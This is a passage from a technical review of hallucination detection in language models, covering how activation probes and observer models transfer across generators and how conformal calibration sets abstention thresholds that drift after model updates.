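The frozen backbone with a new adapter beat the baselines in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. But ACT-ViT also beat the probe when trained only on the target model and dataset, and the two versions differ by only 0.003 on average. Most of the gain over the probe therefore seems to come from reading many layers and tokens, not from what the detector learned on other models. The backbone does transfer, in that it works as well as one trained for the new model. A frozen backbone with random weights would be a useful control, because a trained adapter might do fairly well even with that.

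The test also used the same five datasets as training. The backbone had never processed states from the new model, but it had trained on the other two models' answers to those datasets. The results therefore don't show what happens when both the model and the task are new.

A new model still needs labels to train its adapter. In this test, the adapter trained on each dataset's full training set, which for HotpotQA is about 10,000 answers. The paper also reports that ACT-ViT beat a probe fitted to 10,000 answers using only 1,000, but in that experiment it had already trained on the same model's answers to other datasets. It remains uncertain how few labels a completely new model needs. Computation is a smaller obstacle, since training on all 15 combinations took less than three hours on one processor.

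*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), which proposes a competing detector, later tested ACT-ViT on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to TruthfulQA. AUROC was 0.876 when training and test answers could belong to the same question and 0.854 when they could not. It was 0.785 when comparing several answers to one question, where the question's difficulty is the same for every answer. This suggests that recognising difficult questions accounts for part of ACT-ViT's score, but not all of it.

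### Observers on trivia questions

Observer reading avoids new labels altogether if it works, because a new generator changes only the text. It also works for closed models.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) tested transfer between language models with a more flexible version of the linear probe. PEP inserts a few trainable vectors among the input embeddings, usually at the beginning. The frozen model processes them together with the question and answer, and a linear classifier takes one of the resulting hidden states as input. Training adjusts only the inserted vectors and the classifier, about 25,000 parameters in total for five vectors on Qwen3-8B. The vectors are present only when the model processes the answer for the classifier, so they don't change the model's own behaviour.

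Training takes more compute than it does for an ordinary probe, because every step sends gradients back through the language model. It took about 85 minutes on one H200 processor for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, and 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on mathematics problems.

In the transfer experiment, each detector read the internal states of one model, the observer. It was trained on the observer's own answers to TriviaQA and then also scored answers from other models. One comparison used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and another used the two larger Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 12B. The detector that read Qwen3-32B did best on answers from most of the models. Mrykhin and Malykh conclude that the observer's size matters more than whether it wrote the answers. On a stronger model's answers, detectors with smaller observers generally did worse than the detector that read the stronger model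 itself, though Mrykhin and Malykh call their performance reasonably competitive.

Each detector also usually scored highest on its own model's answers, which Mrykhin and Malykh take as a sign of model-specific patterns. This is weaker evidence, because the answers change with the generator, and one model's errors may be easier to detect than another's. Comparing several observers on the same answers avoids that problem, and the largest observer usually scored highest in that comparison.

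The advantage of larger models may also depend on using PEP. On each Qwen3 model's own TriviaQA answers, the ordinary linear probe got slightly worse as model size increased, from 0.766 to 0.762 to 0.755, while PEP improved from 0.793 to 0.856 to 0.868. A larger model may contain better evidence which a simple probe on one hidden state can't extract.

All the generators answered the same kind of trivia question, so a detector that recognises hard questions would appear to transfer between them. A separate experiment on three datasets makes this plausible. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, PEP applied to the question, before the model had written an answer, beat linear probes applied to the finished answer.

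Detector performance fell far more noticeably when the task changed. With Gemma 3 12B as both generator and observer, Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors on two of the three datasets and tested them on the third. PEP's AUROC was 0.625 on trivia, 0.527 on medical questions and 0.516 on mathematics.

### Observers that check an answer against its sources

When the generator has worked from supplied documents, an observer's task is to judge whether they support the answer, and it can read them itself. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, used a linear probe on Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters to detect unsupported statements in text from any generator. They report that the probe beat other methods by 5 to 27 points, and that manipulating its direction changed how often a generator hallucinated. The second result is evidence that the direction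 affects generation, but not that a learned map can transfer a steering vector between models.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) is the most detailed test of the idea. Its four observers were Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The text came from RAGTruth, in which six generators answered questions, summarised passages or described structured data. Human annotators marked every unsupported span in the responses, and a response counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one.

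The observer model processes the documents, the question and the response in one forward pass, without generating text. The method averages one middle layer's hidden states over the response tokens and rescales each entry of the resulting vector. Principal component analysis then reduces the vector to 512 numbers by keeping the directions in which the training examples vary most, and a logistic regression turns these numbers into a probability. Every step before the final sigmoid is linear, so the finished probe needs only one weight per entry of the original hidden state.

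After training on 15,090 responses, the probes had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 others. The largest observer was best, but the smallest was only 0.015 behind. These are the results by generator for the probe on Qwen2.5-14B, with LettuceDetect for comparison. LettuceDetect is a smaller text encoder, and its developers fine-tuned it on the same annotations to mark unsupported words:

| Generator | Hallucinated responses | LettuceDetect | Probe | Average of both scores |
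|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| All together | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.924 |

The last column weights the two scores almost equally. The probe's six separate results average 0.857, compared with 0.894 for all responses together. In the combined test, a detector also gains by recognising the style of Mistral-7B, because that model hallucinated six times as often as GPT-4. The 0.857 average is therefore the better estimate for a system with a single generator.

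All six generators contributed to the training data, so the table alone doesn't show that the probe works on a new one. Rathmayr and colleagues therefore refitted it with each generator left out in turn. When they kept the amount of training data the same, leaving out the generator raised the average AUROC by 0.002 to 0.004, depending on the observer. However, this test was too easy. RAGTruth has responses from all six generators to each prompt, so the training data still contained the test prompts, with answers from other generators.

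In a stricter version, no test prompt appeared in training, and the average change was −0.003. In a further control, the extra responses that replaced the missing generator's accounted for only about 0.001 of the change. Allowing for differences between generators, Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that an unseen generator lowers performance by no more than about 0.02. This is good evidence of observer reading, at least among generators of the same period that did the same tasks.

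The probe's weights fit only one observer and layer, and they also depend on numerical precision. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used different precisions for fitting and testing, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Switching to a new observer requires running all the labelled texts through it and refitting the probe, but no new labels. This takes less than an hour of processor time per model, plus a search for the best layer if the architecture is unfamiliar. Rathmayr and colleagues expect that a probe would not work on another observer's states without refitting, but they did not test this.

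The probes did less well on parts of HaluEval, which they had not been trained on. AUROCs were 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. The text-only control in PARALLAX showed that HaluEval's true and false answers also differ in wording, which may have raised the question-answering scores.

### Finding the start of an error

PEP's tests compared observers with detectors that read the generator's own states, but only on trivia questions. Rathmayr and colleagues made no such comparison, so their results don't show what a system loses without access to the generator. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, made the comparison on a harder task, finding the exact token where a hallucinated passage begins. They recorded activations from ten layers (five attention and five feed-forward) and trained several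 classifiers to label each token as the beginning of a hallucination, its continuation or neither.

The most informative test used Mistral-7B's answers from RAGTruth. One set of classifiers took Mistral's own activations as input, and another took those of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter observer model. Because SmolLM2 is smaller than Mistral, any advantage of its activations over Mistral's can't be explained by model size.

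Only 57 of the 11,914 test tokens began a hallucination. With classes this uneven, the study used the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flagged tokens that are correct against the share of true beginnings found. Chance is the share of such tokens, about 0.005:

| Classifier | Mistral's own activations | SmolLM2 as observer |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, one token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
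| BiLSTM (reads the sequence in both directions) | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| BiLSTM with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| BiLSTM with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |

A conditional random field (CRF) scores whole sequences of labels, which makes impossible ones, such as a continuation without a beginning, less likely. The observer did better with the three classifiers that use a CRF and worse with the two that don't. The best results on each side were 0.242 and 0.221. With 57 positive tokens and a single training run, this difference is too small to establish a clear advantage, and Gupta and Buscaldi call the evidence preliminary.

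A larger gap appeared when Gemma 2 2B processed text generated by SmolLM2. The observer scored 0.471, compared with 0.362 for the best classifier on SmolLM2's own activations. Gemma was the more capable model, so its broader knowledge may explain the gap. The choice of layers may also have lowered SmolLM2's self-detection score. The study used the layers where average activations for factual and hallucinated tokens differed most in direction. With ten randomly chosen layers instead, the simplest classifier's self-detection score on SmolLM2 rose from 0.330 to 0.380. Gupta and Buscaldi did not repeat the observer tests with random layers.

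### What an observer detects

An observer's hidden states depend only on the text it reads and its own weights, so the generator's uncertainty can affect them only through the wording, for example a hedge such as "probably".

Suppose a generator is asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.45 and "Canberra" 0.40, and writes "Sydney". Its logits show that the choice was close, but the observer receives only the word "Sydney". The observer can flag the answer if it has learned that the capital is Canberra, but it would also flag the answer from a generator that had given "Sydney" a probability of 0.99. If the observer has also learned that the capital is Sydney, it may miss both errors.

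This makes observer reading more like having a second model mark the answer than like monitoring the generator. But probing the observer appears to work better than asking it for a verdict. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same four observers whether a response contained anything unsupported, the probability of "yes" gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728, each at least 0.166 below the probe on the same model. They used one untuned prompt, so better prompting might narrow the gap. The probe had also been trained on 15,090 labelled responses, while the prompted observer had seen none.

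Much of the signal on RAGTruth is available from the text without a large observer. LettuceDetect, which has about 400 million parameters and was trained on the same annotations, came within 0.030 of the best probe. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but length explains little of the probe's success. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

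On trivia without documents, the observer's knowledge probably matters more, which would explain why the largest observer in PEP's tests usually did best. Measuring AUROC separately on questions the observer itself gets wrong could test this. A fall to chance would mean the detector depends on the observer knowing the answer, while a high AUROC would mean the signal comes from the text or the difficulty of the question.

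The difference in knowledge between models can also be an advantage. Tan and colleagues found that another model rarely shares the errors that a generator repeats in every sample, so an observer could catch them. The three observer studies from 2026 did not test such errors separately. A system with access to both models could combine a probe on each, since the probes may miss different errors.

### Conflicting results on RAGTruth

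RAGTruth is also the benchmark on which Hussain and Kantarcioglu found almost every detector near chance. Rathmayr and colleagues got AUROCs near 0.9 from it with a simple linear probe. Both teams read the text with models that had not written it, so the distinction between generator and observer can't explain the difference. Other parts of the set-up differed:

| | Rathmayr and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
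|---|---|---|
| Responses | 15,090 for training, 2,700 for testing | 500 in total, one fifth for testing |
| Labels | Human annotation | Human annotation |
| Observer | Four models, 3 to 14 billion parameters | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Numeric precision | 16-bit | 4-bit |
| Layers, as share of depth | One, at about 50 to 58% | Four, at 60 to 85% |
| Numbers given to the classifier | 512 | 49,164 for DRIFT |
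| AUROC | 0.879 to 0.894 | 0.47 for DRIFT, 0.46 for SAPLMA |

The choice of layers is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap of about 0.4. In preliminary tests by Rathmayr and colleagues, reading the last layer instead of the best one lowered the score by only 0.054 to 0.078. Precision doesn't seem enough to explain the gap either. It was harmful when it differed between fitting and testing, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu report using 4-bit models throughout, apart from one unrelated test. Their probe also reached 0.91 on HaluBench with the same precision and layers.

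Sample size is a more plausible factor. DRIFT had 400 training responses and more than a hundred times as many weights, so it could easily overfit. Even with 15,090 responses, Rathmayr and colleagues' probe overfitted when it used every entry of the hidden state with an ordinary penalty. Its AUROC dropped to between 0.786 and 0.851 until a stronger penalty restored it. But DRIFT also had only 400 training examples on HaluBench, so for this explanation to hold, a small sample would have to do much more harm on RAGTruth than on HaluBench.

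The source documents could matter too. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their input as the full prompt and the response, which for RAGTruth should include the source passages. If their software shortened or dropped those passages, the observer could not have checked the response against them. PARALLAX gives no evidence that this happened. Rathmayr and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.642 to 0.723 with probes trained on ordinary question answering without documents, though those probes also differed in other ways.

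Other results support the higher figures. In tests by Li and colleagues, SAPLMA scored well above chance on RAGTruth's prompts. Earlier work cited by Rathmayr and colleagues reports an AUROC of 0.803 for SAPLMA on RAGTruth responses from Llama models, compared with 0.46 in PARALLAX. Even with 100 test responses, chance alone would not turn a true AUROC near 0.8 into 0.46. PARALLAX's result therefore seems likely to come from its small sample or a processing fault, not a lack of signal in RAGTruth.

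Fitting the Grounding Probe to 400 randomly chosen training responses would show how much of the gap comes from sample size. Running it on PARALLAX's 500 responses would show whether that sample is unusual.

### Which models the evidence covers

The evidence for detector transfer and observer reading comes mostly from small open-weight models that are now one to three years old:

| Study | Models whose states the detector read | Models that wrote the text |
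|---|---|---|
| Bar-Shalom and colleagues | Mistral-7B (2023), Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | The same |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B (2024) | Any generator, by design |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B, and Gemma 3 12B (2025) | The same |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B to 14B, and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Mistral-7B and three Llama 2 models (2023) |
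| Gupta and Buscaldi | Qwen 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Gemma 4 E2B (2026) | SmolLM2 1.7B and Mistral-7B |

Gemma 4 E2B is the only model in the table from 2026, and it served only as an observer of SmolLM2. With one classifier, it reached an F1 score of 0.51 for finding the start of a hallucination, the highest in the study. But it did worse than the older Gemma 2 with each of the other four classifiers, sometimes only slightly.

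The available results for mixture-of-experts and reasoning models concern method transfer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's refitted probes scored 0.889 on HaluBench with Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 0.774 and 0.871 with two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Those models read short finished answers. None of the studies in the table had an observer judge a long chain of reasoning by another model, which is a different task.

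Closed models appear only as generators. The probe on Qwen2.5-14B did worse on the two GPT models, at 0.811 and 0.824, than on any of the four open-weight ones. Stronger generators may make errors that are harder to detect, but GPT-4 produced only 42 hallucinated responses out of 450, so the probe's score on GPT-4 has a margin of error of roughly 0.08 in either direction. A test on a current closed model would need a much larger sample if that model makes fewer errors. At a hallucination rate of 1%, annotators would have to check 4,200 responses to find 42 hallucinated ones.

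## From a score to a decision to answer or abstain

A detector gives each answer a score, but the system that uses it must either show the answer or withhold it, so somebody has to choose a threshold. The right threshold depends on how often the model is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is. A high AUROC isn't enough to choose the threshold, because AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds and the system uses only one.

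### Thresholds, error rates and costs

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 5% of them wrong, and at the chosen threshold the detector catches 80% of the errors and flags 10% of the correct answers:

| | Flagged | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All answers | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The error rate among the answers shown falls from 5% to 1.2%, but 70% of the flagged answers are correct. If the model were wrong only 1% of the time, the same detector would catch 8 errors and flag 99 correct answers, so 93% of the flagged answers would be correct. At an error rate of 30%, only 23% would be. The AUROC is the same in all three cases because it does not depend on the proportion of answers that are wrong.

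This example also assumes a good detector, with an AUROC of about 0.93 if the scores of right and wrong answers have normal distributions with equal variance. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 that flagged 10% of correct answers would catch only 46% of the errors, or 23 of the 50.

Whether the detector is worth using depends on costs. Let withholding a correct answer cost 1 unit and showing a wrong one cost $c$. The detector in the table saves $40c$ and costs 95, so it helps only if $c$ is above about 2.4. The same reasoning applies to a single answer with probability $p$ of being wrong. Showing it brings an expected gain of $1-p$ and an expected loss of $cp$, so the system should show it if

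$$p<\frac{1}{1+c}$$

With $c=4$, the system should show only answers whose risk is below 20%, and with $c=99$, only those below 1%. This rule requires a calibrated probability, which a raw score usually isn't.

Telling a model when to abstain is not a reliable substitute for applying a cutoff to its confidence score outside the model. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested scoring rules with a stated confidence threshold on eight open models. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the models' abstention rates by between −0.6 and +4.8 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.75, applying the cutoff outside the model scored better than the model's own abstention for seven of the eight models.

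### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from examples and comes with a guarantee that holds however good or bad the score is. Suppose an engineer is willing to flag at most 10% of correct answers:

1. Collect $n=99$ answers that people have marked as correct. They should come from the same source as the answers the system will meet, and the detector must not have trained on them.
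2. Compute the risk score of each answer and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error allowance. Here that is $100\times0.9$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. Flag a new answer if its score is above the threshold.

This works if the 99 scores and the score of a new correct answer are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of ranking 90 or lower, which puts it at or below the threshold. Ties can only raise this probability. If the new answers come from harder questions and tend to have higher scores, high ranks become more likely and the argument fails.

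The exact guarantee is that a new correct answer has at most a 10% chance of being flagged, averaged over the random choice of both the calibration answers and the new one. For a particular set of 99 calibration answers, the true rate typically differs from 10% by about 3 percentage points. The rate can also differ between topics, for example 2% on geography and 30% on law. With 99 scores, no finite threshold can guarantee a rate below 1%.

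The guarantee also doesn't cover how many errors the detector catches. A random score would satisfy it while catching only 10% of them. *ConformalGuard* (2026) shows the trade-off for language models that classify emails. With Claude Sonnet 4, conformal calibration cut the false-positive rate from 0.040 to 0.008, but it also cut the share of bad emails caught by 6.3 percentage points. With GPT-4o, detection fell too far to be acceptable in a single deterministic run, and the paper recommends rejecting a scorer in such cases.

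An engineer who wants to limit missed errors must calibrate the threshold on wrong answers. If 5% of answers are wrong, finding 99 wrong ones requires grading about 2,000 answers.

A more common version of the method produces a set of possible answers. The score of a calibration question is one minus the probability the model gave the correct option, and the set for a new question contains every option whose score is at or below the threshold. With a 10% allowance, the set contains the correct option at least 90% of the time. If the system answers when the set has just one option and abstains otherwise, this guarantee doesn't apply to those answers alone.

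Suppose that conformal sets may omit the correct option in 10% of cases, and that a model answers only when its set contains one option. Of 1,000 sets, 600 contain one option, which is wrong in 80 cases, and 20 of the other 400 omit the correct option. The sets fail in 100 cases, which is within the allowance, but 13% of the model's answers are wrong. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested two language models with a 10% allowance and found error rates of 24.5% and 12.1% on the inputs the models answered. The test data also differed from the calibration data, which probably contributed to these error rates.

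### Conformal thresholds on probes

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) combined such thresholds with probes that predict, before a model writes anything, what it will do. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. A linear probe predicted that answer from the last input token's hidden state at layer 18 of 32. If the probe was confident enough, the system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the explanation.

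Across 27 text-classification datasets, this reduced the computation needed for generation by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4%. Accuracy rose on several datasets, partly because the probe tended to mispredict the model's answer when that answer was wrong.

The paper presents the conformal formula and its guarantee, but its experiments set the threshold differently, at the lowest confidence level where at least 90% of the confident predictions on a validation set were right. This method targets accuracy on the cases the system decides, which is what a user wants, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover it. A probe with 80% accuracy has about a 5% chance of getting at least 45 of 50 validation cases right, and trying many thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck. In a test of whether the model would follow a required JSON format, the probe's accuracy on its confident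 predictions fell as low as 84%.

The training labels were the model's own later answers, so nobody had to label the data by hand. A confident prediction therefore means only that the model would probably have given that answer, not that the answer is true. When Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, the results were close to chance. With a score that uninformative, conformal calibration can only make the system abstain on nearly everything.

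### Answer sets from hidden states

Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, used hidden states to rank the candidates for an answer set. Their method, Layerwise CP, samples 10 to 50 responses to each question. At every layer $\ell$, the language head turns the hidden states into token probabilities, both with the question $x$ in the prompt and without it. The score measures how much the question helps to predict the response $y$:

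$$I_\ell=H_\ell(y\mid\varnothing)-H_\ell(y\mid x)$$

$H_\ell$ is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens at layer $\ell$. If it is 2.0 without the question and 0.5 with it, that layer contributes 1.5. The method adds up the layers' contributions, rescales the totals within each question, and weights the result equally with the share of samples that agree on the answer.

The guarantee is that the set contains at least one acceptable answer. Sampling limits this guarantee, because the set can't contain an answer that the model never produced. If 15% of the calibration questions have no acceptable answer among their samples, the method can't guarantee an error rate of 10% or less.

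On MMLU-Pro, with an allowed miss rate of 10%, Layerwise CP's answer sets missed the right answer for 8.7% of questions on average over five models. When the calibration questions came from one academic subject and the test questions from another, its sets missed 11.9%, compared with 14.4% for SConU-Pro, an earlier conformal method. Its sets were also smaller, with 1.80 answers on average instead of 2.17. Hidden states therefore seem to make the ranking more robust, but Wang and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the guarantee holds when the subject changes.

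### Filtering claims about images

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) applies the idea to descriptions of images. It splits each response into separate claims, scores each claim and removes those below a threshold. If no claim is left, the system abstains.

One of the two scores tested is the cosine similarity between a claim's hidden states in the last four layers and in the eight layers before them. It barely separated true claims from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58. For the other score, the same model is prompted to judge whether the claim is true, and its output logits give the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". This score did better, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.82.

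Calibration used 400 images for each task. For each possible threshold, the method computes the average share of false claims among those kept, $\hat R$, and adds a safety margin for chance:

$$\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}\le\alpha$$

With $n=400$ images and $\alpha=\delta=0.1$, the margin is 0.054, so $\hat R$ can be at most 0.046. But the method searches up to 20,000 thresholds, and allowing for that search raises the margin to 0.124. The method therefore guarantees a risk of at most 17% with 90% confidence, although the nominal target was 10%. Because the larger margin alone exceeds 10%, this calculation couldn't certify the target with 400 images even if the calibration set contained no false claims.

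The risk also counts a fully withheld response as zero. Dividing the published risk by the share of responses that still contained claims gives a very different picture:

| Task and model | Score | Responses withheld | Published risk | Risk in the remaining responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, LLaVA-1.5 | Hidden states | 64% | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| | Yes or No | 25% | 0.054 | 0.07 |
| Everyday scenes, Llama-3.2-Vision | Hidden states | 73% | 0.067 | 0.25 |
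| | Yes or No | 13% | 0.037 | 0.04 |
| Birds, cars and dogs, LLaVA-1.5 | Hidden states | 91% | 0.052 | 0.58 |
| | Yes or No | 78% | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Invoices, LLaVA-1.5 | Hidden states | 94% | 0.020 | 0.33 |
| | Yes or No | 40% | 0.075 | 0.13 |

In the test on birds, cars and dogs, the hidden-state score met the guarantee even though more than half of the claims in an average remaining response were false. Only about ten responses remained in that test and six in the invoice test, so these figures are rough. But they contradict the paper's interpretation of the bound, that at least 83% of retained claims are factual in expectation.

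A method that rarely abstains can still remove many true claims. With Qwen3-VL-8B, filtering by the Yes-or-No score never withheld a whole response and removed 79% of the false claims. But false claims were rare, and only 12% of the removed claims were false, so the filter removed more than seven true claims for each false one.

### The labels behind a label-free score

IntroConformal is training-free, and neither score needs labels to compute. But the system could use either score on a new task only after every claim about 400 images had been labeled. GPT models did most of the labeling. In a check of 372 claims, a human annotator agreed with GPT-5.4 on 86%.

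Mistakes in these labels affect the threshold. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels at random, the share of withheld responses rose from 25% to 77%, because the extra apparent errors made the threshold stricter. A judge that consistently accepted a certain kind of false claim could make the threshold too lenient.

Other label-free scores have the same requirement, because labels are the only way to find the error rate among the answers shown. An engineer needs about 300 labelled answers with no errors to establish with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1%.

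An engineer can set the share of questions on which the system abstains without using labels. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) chose thresholds for a target abstention rate on half of the test data and came within 1.2 percentage points of the target on the other half. Setting this rate controls how much work goes to human reviewers, but not how many errors reach users.

### When the model, prompt or domain changes

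A threshold can fail even if the detector ranks cases as well as before. In the five-answer example from the start, the wrong answers have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the right ones have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 flags one of the three right answers. If an update adds 0.25 to every score, the AUROC stays at 0.83, but the same threshold now flags two of the three right answers.

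Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on 16 public model updates. Their probes detected harmful prompts, not wrong answers. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model without changing the probe or threshold. Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the instruction-tuned one raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Updating the instruction-tuned model from version 0.1 to 0.2 instead reduced the share of harmful prompts caught from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

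The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first part of the study, which mostly compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In the second part, which mostly covered updates to models that were already instruction-tuned, the rate doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. The two parts also used different input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

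Shire and Kim corrected the threshold by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and recomputing it, which brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target. Recomputing the threshold doesn't necessarily restore detection, however. After the first Mistral update, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update.

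Error detection is harder to repair in this way because a new model writes new answers, and the old correctness labels don't apply to them. A harmless prompt, by contrast, remains harmless when a new model processes it. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study of probes that predict a vision-language model's errors, which also found that rankings stayed stable while calibration drifted. The study showed that no correction computed only from unlabelled scores can work for every update.

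Thresholds on output probabilities can drift too. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* followed four training recipes from supervised fine-tuning to preference training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Retraining a model to state calibrated confidence doesn't remove the problem, since the calibration of RLCR, which does this, also got worse on unfamiliar tasks.

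Moving to a new domain can hurt performance more than switching to a new model. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) used a probe to decide when a video model had received enough evidence to answer. On an outside benchmark, the probe's accuracy was 14% with the original threshold and 87% with a threshold chosen using labeled data from the new domain. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) found that probes trained on English still ranked problems usefully in other languages, but the same predicted probability corresponded to different success rates across languages.

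The surrounding conversation also affects coverage. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated each model on its own first-round answers, allowing a 10% error rate. Once the models began to conform to one another, Llama's coverage fell to about 72%, below the 90% target.

The work needed therefore depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to redo | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Costs or error allowance | Choose a new threshold from the stored scores | None, if the calibration set is large enough |
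| Model that writes the answers | Generate and score new answers, check the ranking, reset the threshold | Yes |
| Observer only | Rescore the stored answers, refit the probe, reset the threshold | None, if the answers are still typical |
| Prompt or context | Generate and score new answers, reset the threshold | Yes, if the answers change |
| Domain or language | Collect new cases, check the ranking, reset the threshold | Yes |

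Between these checks, an engineer can monitor the share of answers that the detector flags, but a change in that share can have more than one cause. In the example with 1,000 answers, the detector flags 13.5%. If the model's error rate doubles to 10%, the share rises to 17%. It also rises to 17% if the error rate stays the same but the detector starts to flag 13.7% of correct answers instead of 10%. To tell which has happened, the engineer has to mark new answers as correct or wrong.
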